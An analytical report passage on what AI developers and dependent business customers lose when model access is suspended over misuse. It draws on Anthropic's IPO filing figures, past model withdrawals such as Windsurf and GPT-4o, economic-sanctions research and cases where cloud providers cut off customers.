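There are few measurements of what it costs to move prompts, agents (systems in which a model carries out tasks by itself) or fine-tuned models between developers, but companies' behavior gives some indication. *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra, reports that many businesses use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new models come out. It also relays a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built one of its own models on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

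These are software companies with engineers who know several models well, and some of them sell a choice of models to their own users, so their costs of moving are likely to be near the bottom of the range. An insurer whose claims staff write its prompts would take longer to move. Fine-tuning, or training a model further on the customer's own examples, adds another step, because the customer usually cannot take a fine-tuned closed model with it. It can keep the examples, fine-tune a new model on them and repeat its tests.

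How much quality the insurer would lose depends on the replacement. Another leading developer's model may be just as good, but that developer may forbid the same misuse. The insurer could fall back on a downloaded open-weight model, which no developer can withdraw remotely. Epoch AI, a research group, found that on an index combining many tests, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The difference in score was similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

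If the insurer's claims process worked well on last summer's best closed model, an open-weight model should now be able to do roughly the same work. Most of the loss from a withdrawal would then come from the weeks spent switching models, and relatively little from using a weaker model afterwards. This conclusion is safest for simple, repetitive processes such as mail sorting and invoice checking. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert expected open models to gain ground in repetitive automation.

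Public test scores may make open models look better than they are, though. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, used 17 sets of test questions. Open models were four to six months behind on the public sets and eight to ten months behind on the private ones, possibly because some developers train their models towards the published questions. A customer can avoid this problem by using its own tests, which no developer has seen.

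### What the developer would lose

In the prospectus for its November 2026 stock-market listing, Anthropic reported revenue of $33.242bn for the first nine months of the year. Sacra, citing the filing, reports that the five largest customers provided about 25 percent of this and that none provided more than 10 percent, so the five paid about $1.7bn each on average. More than 11,900 customers had each paid at least $100,000 over the previous year. Together they paid $26.1bn, an average of at most about $2.2m each.

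Anthropic's revenue used to depend more heavily on single customers. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI relaying Reuters, reports that two unnamed customers each provided 12 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. That revenue was close to $4.6bn, so each customer paid about $550m. Losing either would have hurt Anthropic more in 2025 than losing a customer of the same size would now.

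If the insurer pays $10m a year, its bill is trivial to Anthropic, which earned that much about every 80 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. If suspending the insurer cost Anthropic $100m, almost all of that would therefore have to come from something other than the insurer's payments.

Anthropic's losses from a suspension would most likely come from other customers. Usage-based fees made up 79 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many of its contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). At the third quarter's rate, the company's revenue is about $68bn a year. If the suspension alarmed customers who provide 0.15 percent of that into leaving, Anthropic would lose about $100m a year. Whether they left would depend on whether they saw the suspension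 as enforcement or as hold-up.

Anthropic also has large fixed costs. According to Sacra, it owes $69.8bn under purchase commitments and leases in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and Kahn notes that it must pay much of its cloud bill however little its customers use. By Kahn's figures, running the models for customers cost it $2.4bn in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.28bn. If a customer leaves and its share of the computing capacity sits idle, Anthropic loses most of what the customer used to pay. If capacity is short, Anthropic can sell that share to someone else and may lose almost nothing. In the third quarter it spent $5bn on expensive short-term capacity, so a customer leaving then might have saved it money.

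A dispute with a customer can also cost the developer more than the revenue from that customer's account. Sales through Amazon and Google brought in 47 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the prospectus. Both companies also invest in Anthropic and compete with it. Together with Microsoft, they had sold it at least $269bn of future computing power, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026). A dispute with any of the three could therefore affect Anthropic's sales and the computing power its other customers rely on.

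A government whose departments spend very little on a model can still retaliate, because it decides what the developer may export and who may buy from it. Anthropic warned investors that government actions and attitudes could cost it revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlights the Pentagon among the risks in the prospectus. Companies list many risks in such documents because investors can sue over omissions, so a warning like this is weak evidence of how likely the loss is.

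Far fewer figures are public for OpenAI. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites a leaked financial statement that put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07bn, so a customer accounting for 5 percent of revenue would have paid about $650m. Close to half of OpenAI's $34bn in costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power. A breakdown by customer would be more useful, since total revenue doesn't show how much comes from any one customer.

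### The revenue from customers who break the rules

Anthropic has estimated how much revenue enforcement might cost it. Customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms provided an estimated 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7bn to $2.3bn. The low end is about what each of its five largest customers paid on average. The figure covers revenue earned before Anthropic restricted or closed the accounts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The company expanded its detection systems in August and September and expects the share to shrink. It also warned that some of these customers could return under new accounts.

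The estimate is evidence that a developer will give up significant revenue in total to enforce its rules. It is weaker evidence that a developer would cut off any one large customer, because Anthropic did not say how the revenue was divided. The revenue could have come from many small accounts, which Anthropic bans routinely. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025. The 5 to 7 percent also includes breaches of the commercial terms, which need not involve harmful use. Some customers may fix the problem and stay, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) notes that the figure is not a forecast of how much business Anthropic will lose.

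A developer can get a more useful version of this figure by grouping the violations it has found by customer size and calculating how often it withdrew access in each group. If it suspended 90 percent of small violators but only 2 percent of large ones, large customers are right to doubt its threats to suspend them.

### Windsurf and GPT-4o

Two withdrawals unrelated to misuse give some idea of how customers cope. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the Claude capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, a coding tool that offered several developers' models. Reports had just appeared that OpenAI would buy Windsurf for $3bn. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also cited a shortage of computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude 3.x access on Windsurf* (2025).

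Windsurf had less than a week's notice of the cut-off. It could still buy some access to Claude from other companies, but not enough to meet demand, according to the *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) from Cognition, which later bought Windsurf after the OpenAI deal collapsed. Windsurf removed direct access to the affected models for free and trial users and told them to supply their own API key, which they could buy from Anthropic. Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access* reports that Windsurf also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to draw demand away from Claude. By July 16, about six weeks after the cut-off, all paying users had direct access to a newer Claude model.

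If Windsurf had built its product on Claude alone, those six weeks could have ruined it. But it could keep operating from the first day because Gemini was already connected and users already knew how to switch. The insurer would have that advantage only if it had connected a second model beforehand. Neither company published its losses, so the case is better evidence about time and fallbacks than about money. Other customers may also have concluded that Anthropic would withdraw access for commercial reasons, and those who did will find it harder to believe that a later withdrawal is about misuse.

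OpenAI affected far more people when it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. It reversed the decision within 24 hours after an outcry from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). Some users had grown attached to the model's style. Others had told the company they needed more time to move important uses, such as generating creative ideas, to other models (OpenAI, 2026). On its second attempt, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. Software that used the model through OpenAI's API kept working.

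No single subscriber had any bargaining power over OpenAI, but together they got the model back in a day. A developer that counts only the revenue of its largest accounts would miss this kind of risk. By January 2026, only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, so most people seem to have moved on within six months. The percentage probably understates how attached the remaining users were, because The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. If the 0.1 percent is a share of all users, that total includes many who could not have chosen GPT-4o. ChatGPT also has so many users that even 0.1 percent could be hundreds of thousands of people.

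### Harm to people who took no part

Researchers have mostly measured how bans and outages affected the people using the model, so these cases provide little evidence about collateral harm. For the insurer, an estimate of that harm should count the policyholders waiting for a payment, whose number depends on how the backlog grows.

Suppose the insurer receives 2,000 claims a day and its staff can handle 500 by hand. During a ten-day suspension, 15,000 claims pile up. If the insurer can process 2,500 a day once the service returns, it clears only 500 of the backlog each day and needs another 30 days to catch up. The total delay is 300,000 claim-days. A five-day suspension would cause 75,000. Halving the suspension therefore removes three-quarters of the delay, so a developer that fears collateral harm gains a lot from keeping suspensions short. For the same reason, a three-hour outage that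 caused no complaints is poor evidence that a three-week withdrawal would be tolerable.

Some delays also matter more than others. A week's wait for a new windshield is a nuisance, but a family whose house has burned down may need money for a hotel tonight. The insurer could have its staff process urgent claims first, if it can identify them without the model. If 10 percent of claims are urgent, or 200 a day, the staff could pay all of them on time, and only claims that can wait would be delayed.

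Anthropic has a legal reason to take these people into account. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. That duty can also favor withdrawing access. If the model is wrongly refusing claims, the people affected include the policyholders whose claims it refuses.

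### A worksheet

The customer and the developer can each fill in part of the worksheet below. Both should do it before any dispute, when neither has much to gain from a particular answer.

| Quantity | How to measure it in a rehearsal | What a guess usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Days to restore service | Move a random sample of processes, and the riskiest one, to another supplier. Time each from the first request for approval until it passes its tests. | Legal and security reviews, which extra engineers cannot speed up |
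| Share of processes without a fallback | Block the model's key for one process at a time, for half a day, and record which processes keep working. | A "second supplier" that resells the same developer's model |
| People affected | Count the cases that arrive, the cases that staff complete and the urgent cases during the block. Calculate the backlog for longer suspensions. | Customers of other companies that use the service indirectly |
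| Revenue at stake | Run a mock suspension on the billing records. List every account and reseller that would stop paying, and subtract the cost of serving them. | Other customers' reactions, which no rehearsal can reproduce |

The insurer can limit the risk of a rehearsal by starting on a quiet day with copies of old claims. It eventually has to test with live work, because staff who know an exercise is harmless may not try hard to get around the problem. Lost skills take longer to notice than broken software. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) describes a study in which office workers went without language models for four days, kept diaries and then gave interviews. The insurer could do the same with one claims team to find out which tasks people can no longer do well by hand.

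The developer cannot run most of these tests itself, so it has to rely on the customer's results. A customer might exaggerate its losses to discourage a suspension, or understate them to reassure its regulator. Raw records, such as the time at which each process failed and recovered, are harder to distort than a summary figure. The developer can check some of them against its own logs, which show when requests stopped and resumed.

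The developer can at least estimate a range for the lost revenue instead of making a single guess. It might calculate the cost of the suspension if no other customers leave, if customers who bring in 0.15 percent of its revenue leave, and if customers who bring in 1 percent leave. On Anthropic's third-quarter figures, the first-year cost would be about $10m, $110m and $690m respectively, before subtracting any savings on computing.

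The insurer's own estimate may change just as much. If the insurer found in the rehearsal that fifteen of its processes had no fallback, instead of the ten it had listed, its expected loss from a 30-day cut-off would rise from $200m to about $270m. The insurer would then know which five processes to fix first.

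## What sanctions and export controls show about cutting off a dependent target

A rehearsal can show how a suspension would harm the insurer, but not whether a supplier would carry it out. The fullest record of such decisions comes from governments, which have threatened hundreds of times since 1945 to cut other countries off from trade, money or technology. Researchers call the threatening government the sender and the threatened country or company the target. Sanctions restrict dealings with a target to change its behavior. Export controls require a license to sell the target certain goods, often to keep those goods from it permanently.

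### Threats and sanctions in the statistics

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes TIES, a dataset of 1,412 cases in which one or more countries threatened or imposed sanctions on another. The senders imposed sanctions in 845 cases and only threatened them in the other 567. In 576 cases the target gave in at least partly or the two sides negotiated a settlement, and 262 of those successes came before any sanctions began.

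Senders therefore succeeded in about 46 percent of the cases that stopped at a threat and 37 percent of those that went on to sanctions. The first figure overstates how well threats work, because threats that failed and led to sanctions are counted in the second group. In both figures, the 388 cases with a pending or unknown outcome count as failures. Excluding those cases raises the overall success rate from 41 to 56 percent. If they are included but negotiated settlements don't count as successes, the rate is 27 percent.

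Studies that look only at imposed sanctions have a more serious problem, because they leave out targets that give in to a threat. Suppose a developer warns ten customers about misuse. Six need the model too much to risk losing it, so they comply at once. The developer suspends the other four, and one of them gives in. Someone who studied only the suspensions would see one success in four, although the developer got its way with seven of the ten customers. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argued that this kind of selection makes sanctions look weaker than they are, and that most successes should come at the threat stage. In TIES, 45 percent of successes came at that stage, which is less than he predicted, but a study of imposed sanctions would leave all of them out.

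TIES also leaves out standing threats, such as the general understanding that the US will punish countries that test nuclear weapons. If it included them, nearly every country would count as a success. A usage policy is also a standing threat, so the dataset is evidence about what happens after a developer has accused a customer, but it doesn't show how many customers behave well because the policy exists.

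In the remaining 305 cases that stopped at a threat, the sender backed down, the dispute went quiet or the outcome is unknown. TIES counts a threat as dropped after a year without news of it. Even allowing for the unknown outcomes, empty threats seem to be common among governments, and there is no obvious reason why companies would follow through more often.

Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, used an earlier version of the dataset to test eighteen possible causes of success. They ran a regression for every combination of the eighteen, 262,143 in all, to see which results held across models. Two held for both threats and imposed sanctions: senders succeeded more often when the target faced severe costs and when the senders acted through an international institution. The sender's own costs had no systematic effect.

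A developer's losses may still affect its threats. A government that would lose too much by imposing sanctions may never threaten them, in which case the dispute isn't in the data. The measure is also crude, since it separates only major or severe costs from minor ones.

A target's dependence on trade with the sender was associated with success once sanctions were in place, though the link was statistically significant in only about half the models in the combined analysis. For threats alone, the relationship was unclear. Bapat and colleagues call this a puzzle. One possible explanation, which also applied to the deeply integrated customer, is that dependence raises both the target's loss if the sender acts and its doubt that the sender will. Imposing sanctions removes that doubt but not the loss. They did not test this explanation, and others could fit.

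Another analysis of TIES, summarized in *Replication Data for: Success of Economic Sanctions Threats*, found that threats worked much better as the economic cost to the target rose. Threats also did better relative to imposed sanctions when there was less uncertainty between the two sides and when the sender's leaders would suffer more politically at home for backing down. A developer that has publicly promised to enforce a rule is in a similar position to those leaders.

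Governments have moved away from cutting targets off completely. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) report in *Economic Sanctions* that complete trade bans affected 3 percent of all pairs of countries in the early 1990s but less than 0.1 percent since 2003, even though the overall use of sanctions has grown rapidly. They suggest that the collateral damage deters governments from imposing complete bans. About 80 percent of the sanctions in force between pairs of countries in 2023 did not restrict trade in goods and relied on measures such as travel bans and frozen assets.

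### How soon relief came

In each of the six cut-offs below, some relief came within 11 weeks. In three, it came within 17 days and before the target had conceded anything.

| Target | What it lost | Start | First relief | What the target's side had conceded by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rusal | Dealings with US companies and most business in dollars | April 6, 2018 | April 23, 2018 | Nothing |
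| ZTE | US parts and software | April 16, 2018 | July 2, 2018 | A $1bn penalty and a new board |
| Huawei | US parts, software and technology | May 16, 2019 | May 20, 2019 | Nothing |
| Chinese chip designers | US chip-design software | Late May 2025 | July 2, 2025 | Faster approval of rare-earth exports |
| Nayara Energy | Microsoft email and other services | July 22, 2025 | July 30, 2025 | Nothing |
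| Companies half owned by firms on US control lists | Goods that need an export license | September 29, 2025 | November 10, 2025 | A pause in China's own new export controls |

The table shows many ways a cut-off can weaken after it has begun. Its cases are not a fair sample, though, because reversals attract more attention than cut-offs that last. One cut-off that lasted began in March 2022, when the European Union removed VTB, one of Russia's largest banks, from the main international payment-messaging network. The bank was still off it three years later.

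### Exemptions for people who depend on the target

Rusal made about 6 percent of the world's aluminum when the US Treasury sanctioned its main owner, Oleg Deripaska, and the companies he controlled. Within two weeks the price of aluminum rose from about $2,000 a ton to more than $2,700. Rusal also owned a refinery in Ireland that supplied smelters elsewhere in Europe, which could not quickly replace it. On April 23 the Treasury extended the deadline for customers to end their dealings with Rusal from June 5 to October 23, and offered to lift the sanctions if Deripaska gave up control.

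The US then extended the deadline several more times. In January 2019 it removed Rusal from the sanctions list after Deripaska agreed to reduce his stake in the parent company from about 70 percent to under 45 percent, though Deripaska himself stayed on the list. The US had won a real concession, but the full cut-off never took effect. Other companies with a large share of an essential market could reasonably conclude they would get more time too.

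The Treasury made progress once it separated the man it wanted to punish from the company that others relied on. A developer could sometimes do the same. If one manager at the insurer had ordered staff to skip the review of refused claims, the developer could demand that the insurer put someone else in charge of the process before suspending anything policyholders needed.

In Huawei's case, the people who needed protection lived in the country that imposed the restrictions. Small carriers in rural America had built their networks on Huawei's cheap equipment and needed its software updates. Four days after restricting sales to the company, the Commerce Department issued a 90-day license allowing continued support for existing networks and phones. It extended the license five times, keeping it in force for nearly 15 months.

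The carriers needed money as well as time. Congress first provided $1.9bn to replace Chinese equipment, which was far too little, and added about $3.1bn only in December 2024, more than four years after the last license had expired. A wind-down period gives a dependent customer time to switch suppliers, but a customer that can't pay for the switch will be just as exposed when the period ends, and the sender must then extend the deadline again or accept the damage.

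After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, European governments cut seven Russian banks off from the payment-messaging network SWIFT, but not Sberbank or Gazprombank, which handled payments for the oil and gas Europe relied on. The US also allowed energy payments through the banks it had sanctioned, under a license that it kept renewing until March 2025. The exemptions kept European homes heated but left Russia with its main source of export income.

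Europe used the time to reduce its dependence on Russian gas, which also fell because Russia itself cut off much of the supply. Russian pipelines supplied more than 40 percent of the EU's gas imports in 2021 and around 10 percent in 2024. The EU removed Sberbank from SWIFT in June 2022, and the US sanctioned Gazprombank in November 2024. The exemption had delayed these steps until they would do less harm to the countries imposing them.

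An earlier exemption, for oil, turned out worse. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League of Nations restricted its trade and credit but left out oil, partly because members feared for their own economies. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, describes how Italy stockpiled goods, made more at home and even collected gold wedding rings from its citizens. Italy held out until the League gave up the sanctions. Oil was the import that mattered most to the war, so the League had exempted what it most needed to cut off.

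A developer can judge an exemption the same way. If the insurer uses the same process to refuse and pay claims, exempting that process because policyholders need it allows the misuse to continue.

Precise targeting doesn't always confine the damage either. Iacoviello cites Keerati's finding that the 2014 US sanctions on particular Russian companies made credit scarcer for other Russian companies, which shrank more than the sanctioned ones did. Something similar could happen inside the insurer if it responded to the suspension of one process by taking staff from another.

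### ZTE's near shutdown

The US came closest to destroying a dependent target with ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. In 2017 ZTE admitted illegally sending American technology to Iran and promised to discipline the employees responsible. The Commerce Department found that ZTE had paid many of them bonuses and lied about it. In April 2018 the department barred American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years.

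ZTE, which employed around 75,000 people, relied on American chips and Google's Android software, and it stopped its main operations within about three weeks of the US ban. On May 13 President Trump, who was negotiating with China over trade, announced that he was working to get the company back into business because too many Chinese jobs were at stake. Under the settlement that followed, ZTE paid $1bn, put another $400m in escrow, replaced its board and accepted outside monitors for ten years. The US lifted the ban on July 13 but kept the right to reimpose it.

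The ZTE case is good evidence that dependence gives a supplier power. Few other penalties would have made a large company replace its whole board in weeks. But the penalty was so severe that the US president wanted to end it. Its replacement resembles the bond that might deter the insurer, because ZTE would lose the $400m if it broke the rules again.

American suppliers had no say in the decision. Acacia Communications, an optical component maker, had earned about 30 percent of its 2017 revenue from ZTE, and its shares fell by about a third on the day of the ban.

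### Retaliation by targets that control something the sender needs

In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, China began requiring licenses to export several rare-earth metals and the magnets made from them. Carmakers in other countries soon ran short. In late May the US Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, which supplied most of China's chip-design software, that they needed licenses to sell it there. Engineers can't design a modern chip without such software, so the threat to Chinese companies was serious. About six weeks later, China agreed to approve rare-earth exports faster, and the US dropped the license requirement.

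The software companies could not undo the effects so quickly. Synopsys had earned about 16 percent of its revenue in China the year before. In September it reported weak results, and its shares fell by more than a third in a day. It blamed the results partly on the restrictions, which it said had disrupted new chip projects at Chinese customers, and partly on problems at a large manufacturing customer. Customers who have lost access once may hesitate to start a new project with the same supplier after they get it back.

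The two governments soon repeated the exchange on a larger scale. The Commerce Department keeps lists of foreign companies that can't receive certain American goods without a license. Until September 2025, a listed company could often buy through a subsidiary that was not on the list. The affiliates rule closed this gap by extending the restrictions to any company at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. Kharon, a company that sells sanctions data, explains that stakes are added together, so the rule would cover a business if two listed companies each owned 25 percent of it.

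On October 9 China announced much broader controls on rare earths. Three weeks later the two presidents agreed to a truce, and each side suspended its new rules for a year. Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) warned their clients in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that the American rule would return automatically in November 2026 unless the government acted. The Bureau of Industry and Security has since extended the suspension until January 10, 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). According to Kharon, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signaled the extension in September and pointed to talks on a wider deal with China.

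The affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks and has been a bargaining chip for more than a year. Using it this way may help the US in trade talks, but it weakens the rule's original message that particular companies should not get the technology. A developer would send the same mixed signal if it lifted a suspension for misuse in return for a larger contract. Other customers would learn that they could end a suspension by spending more, and honest ones might suspect the developer of hold-up.

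The most recent US rule covers remote access, so it is the closest of these cases to a developer withdrawing a hosted model. Since 2009, the US had held that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could therefore use them in data centers in other countries.

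Since November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required companies to get a license before supplying advanced chips to a data center that they know will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of a standard measure of chip performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work among linked data centers. The rule also applies if a data center starts serving such customers after it has received the chips.

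Data centers that were already serving these customers have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one face restrictions on future supplies. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, because the US does not regard them as the same kind of security threat. The rule also has a size threshold, and it relies on data centers to find out who owns their customers.

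China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the US persisted with its restrictions, according to the Chinese state-media report *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026). The warning came days before a meeting between the two presidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). The rule is too new to judge, but the two governments have already traded away one set of controls in very similar circumstances.

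### Targets that build substitutes

US export controls cut Huawei off from the most advanced chips and from Google's apps, and its revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021. Huawei then developed its own operating system, and in 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made in China. By 2024 its revenue had almost returned to the 2020 level. The US had done Huawei great harm for several years, but it could not do the same harm again, because Huawei no longer needed many of the things it had lost.

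Iacoviello argues that when sanctions rise gradually, the target takes the slow start as a sign of weak commitment and has time to find other suppliers. A sudden, broad cut-off by many countries leaves it fewer ways to get around the sanctions. This argument seems to contradict Schelling's advice to make threats in small steps.

Whether a developer should withdraw access gradually or all at once depends on its goal. If it wants the insurer to restore human review, small steps work well, and it matters little if the insurer also connects a second model. If it wants to deny a customer a dangerous capability, such as developing a weapon, it should cut off the dangerous use all at once, because the customer can treat each small step as a warning to save its prompts and test another model.

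A target also has more reason to build substitutes if it expects the restrictions to stay in place whatever it does. Iacoviello gives the example of controls on exporting chip-making technology to China, which few people expect a change in Chinese policy to end. A customer that doubts a developer's promise to restore access once the problem is fixed will likewise spend its money on moving to alternatives. The promise would be easier to believe if the developer had promptly restored other customers' access.

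### When software companies carry out the sanctions

In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner that is about 49 percent owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft and accounts for around 8 percent of India's refining capacity. Four days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court on July 28, arguing that it had paid for its licenses and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services by July 30, before the court ruled.

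The suspension lasted about eight days. Because Microsoft hosted the services, it could switch them off remotely and back on just as easily. That limits the harm from a mistaken suspension, but it also makes a suspension easier to reverse under pressure. Nayara needed only to find a court in its own country that might order Microsoft to restore service. Nayara had also begun moving its email to Rediff, an Indian provider, so Microsoft stood to lose business even though the suspension was brief.

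Microsoft was following a government's order, or believed it was. A developer that suspends a customer under its own usage policy has no such order to cite, but it can rely on a contractual right that the customer accepted. A court may be more willing to respect that right than another jurisdiction's sanctions.

The International Criminal Court reacted more strongly to a smaller loss. In February 2025 the US sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, which made it risky for American companies to provide him with services. In May, news outlets reported that he had lost his Microsoft email account and switched to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan being disconnected.

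Both versions could be true, since one person can lose an account while the institution keeps its service. Who decided to disconnect him is still disputed. Either way, the withdrawal was about as narrow as possible, because everyone else at the court could keep working.

Even so, by the end of October the court had confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. The court, with about 1,800 workstations, was a small customer for Microsoft. But other European institutions used the same software and also worried about losing access, and Microsoft has promised European governments that it will contest orders to cut them off.

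Even a narrow suspension can alarm a customer that has no way to prevent the next one. The International Criminal Court had reason to fear that the US would sanction more of its officials, as it later did, and that Microsoft would have little choice but to comply. A customer that loses access for one process because of a clear breach, and can avoid another suspension by following the rules, has less reason to leave.

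### Where companies differ from states

A government can order every company under its authority to stop supplying a target, and can punish those that refuse. ZTE, for example, could not turn to another American chip supplier when one stopped. A developer controls only its own service, and its nearest equivalent to a government order would be an agreement with competitors to refuse the same customer, which could break competition law.

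Governments also recruit allies, which seems to help. In TIES, the target gave in at least partly in 51 percent of cases with several senders and 31 percent of cases with one, although countries may find it easier to unite behind demands that were likely to succeed anyway. A developer that acts alone is in the position of a single sender.

The most important difference between governments and developers may be who loses money when a target is cut off. The US government earned almost nothing from ZTE, and Acacia's shareholders bore much of the loss from cutting it off. Governments do feel such losses indirectly, through voters and industries that complain about the price of aluminum. A developer that suspends a large customer is both the sender and the supplier, so it loses the revenue itself. The finding that senders' costs have no systematic effect is therefore a poor guide to how a developer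 will behave.

Other differences favor the developer. Few customers other than cloud companies and governments can retaliate as China did. Countries also resist sanctions over matters they consider vital. Felbermayr and colleagues recall that when Russia invaded Ukraine, nearly all researchers expected sanctions to damage its economy but not to persuade it to withdraw. The insurer has much less at stake, since reviewing refused claims would cost it a few million dollars. It might therefore comply under a threat too weak to change a government's policy.

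## What happened when cloud and internet companies cut off large customers

A cloud or internet company that cuts off a customer for breaking its rules loses that customer's revenue, as an AI developer would. Few have publicly cut off a large customer. The cases below differ in how dependent the customer was on the provider, how much the provider cut off, how much notice it gave, whether a court or a competitor undid the effect, and whether the misuse stopped.

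| Provider and customer | Customer's dependence | What the provider cut off | Notice | Court or competitor | Did the misuse stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and Facebook, January 2019 | Staff used the apps every day | Internal iPhone apps | Little or none | Neither; Apple restored the apps after about a day | Yes on iPhones, and about three weeks later on Android |
| Amazon and Parler, January 2021 | Could not operate without a host | Everything | About a day | A court refused to intervene; another host took Parler after five weeks | Partly |
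| DigiCert and Alegeus, July 2024 | Hundreds of clients used its websites | Website certificates | 24 hours | A court blocked the step for a few days | There was no misuse |
| Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200, September 2025 | Kept a vast archive of phone calls | Some storage and AI services | Days, but seven weeks after a press report | The unit reportedly planned to move to Amazon | Unknown outside Microsoft's servers |

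### Amazon's suspension of Parler

Parler, a social network with about 15 million accounts, competed with Twitter and removed as few posts as it could. It ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. On January 9, 2021, three days after supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend all services the following night. AWS said it had complained to Parler for weeks about posts that encouraged violence. Parler went offline as scheduled and sued AWS the next morning.

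In *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), Judge Barbara Rothstein of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington refused to make AWS restore Parler's service while the case continued. Parler argued that AWS owed it 30 days to fix any breach, and one clause of the contract did provide for that. But the next clause let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, and AWS could suspend immediately for any breach. Parler did not deny that it was in breach, and it admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence.

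AWS insisted that it had only suspended Parler, not terminated the contract. The judge thought the distinction didn't matter, because the contract allowed both in the same circumstances. The distinction would matter more under Anthropic's standard terms, which allow immediate suspension but usually require 30 days' notice before termination.

Parler also argued that the suspension threatened it with extinction. The judge accepted that such an injury may be irreparable, but noted that Parler had admitted money could compensate for much of it. She gave more weight to AWS's argument that hosting violent posts would endanger the public. Parler's complete dependence on AWS was not enough to win it even a temporary reprieve.

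Parler's chief executive, John Matze, said the company had avoided relying on Amazon's own software and might be offline for up to a week. But other suppliers dropped Parler too, and Apple and Google removed its app from their stores. When the judge ruled on January 21, the company had only a bare-bones web presence through a Russian-owned service, as Rosenblatt (2021) reported in *Parler loses early legal battle*. It returned on February 15 with a small hosting company, after five weeks offline. Apple let the app back into its store in May, after Parler agreed to hide from iPhone users some hateful posts that remained visible elsewhere.

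The technical work of moving was probably a small part of what made switching hard for Parler. Most of the delay came from finding a company willing to serve it. An AI customer that has already tested a second model can face the same delay if that model's developer objects to the same misuse.

### Apple's suspension of Facebook's internal apps

Facebook was in a much stronger position with Apple than Parler was with Amazon. Many people would not have wanted an iPhone that couldn't run Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, so removing those apps would have hurt Apple as well.

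Apple could take a smaller step against Facebook. It gives large companies a signing certificate, a digital credential that lets iPhones run apps made for the companies' own staff without Apple's usual review. In January 2019, the news site TechCrunch reported that Facebook had used its certificate to distribute a research app to the public, including teenagers. Facebook paid users up to $20 a month to let it record what they did on their phones. The year before, Apple had pressed Facebook to withdraw a similar app from the App Store.

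Apple revoked Facebook's certificate the day after the report. The research app and every other app that relied on the certificate stopped working on iPhones, including test versions of Facebook's products and the apps its staff used for messages and shuttle-bus timetables. Facebook's public apps were unaffected. Apple restored the certificate about a day later. That week, Apple also revoked Google's certificate for a few hours over a similar app.

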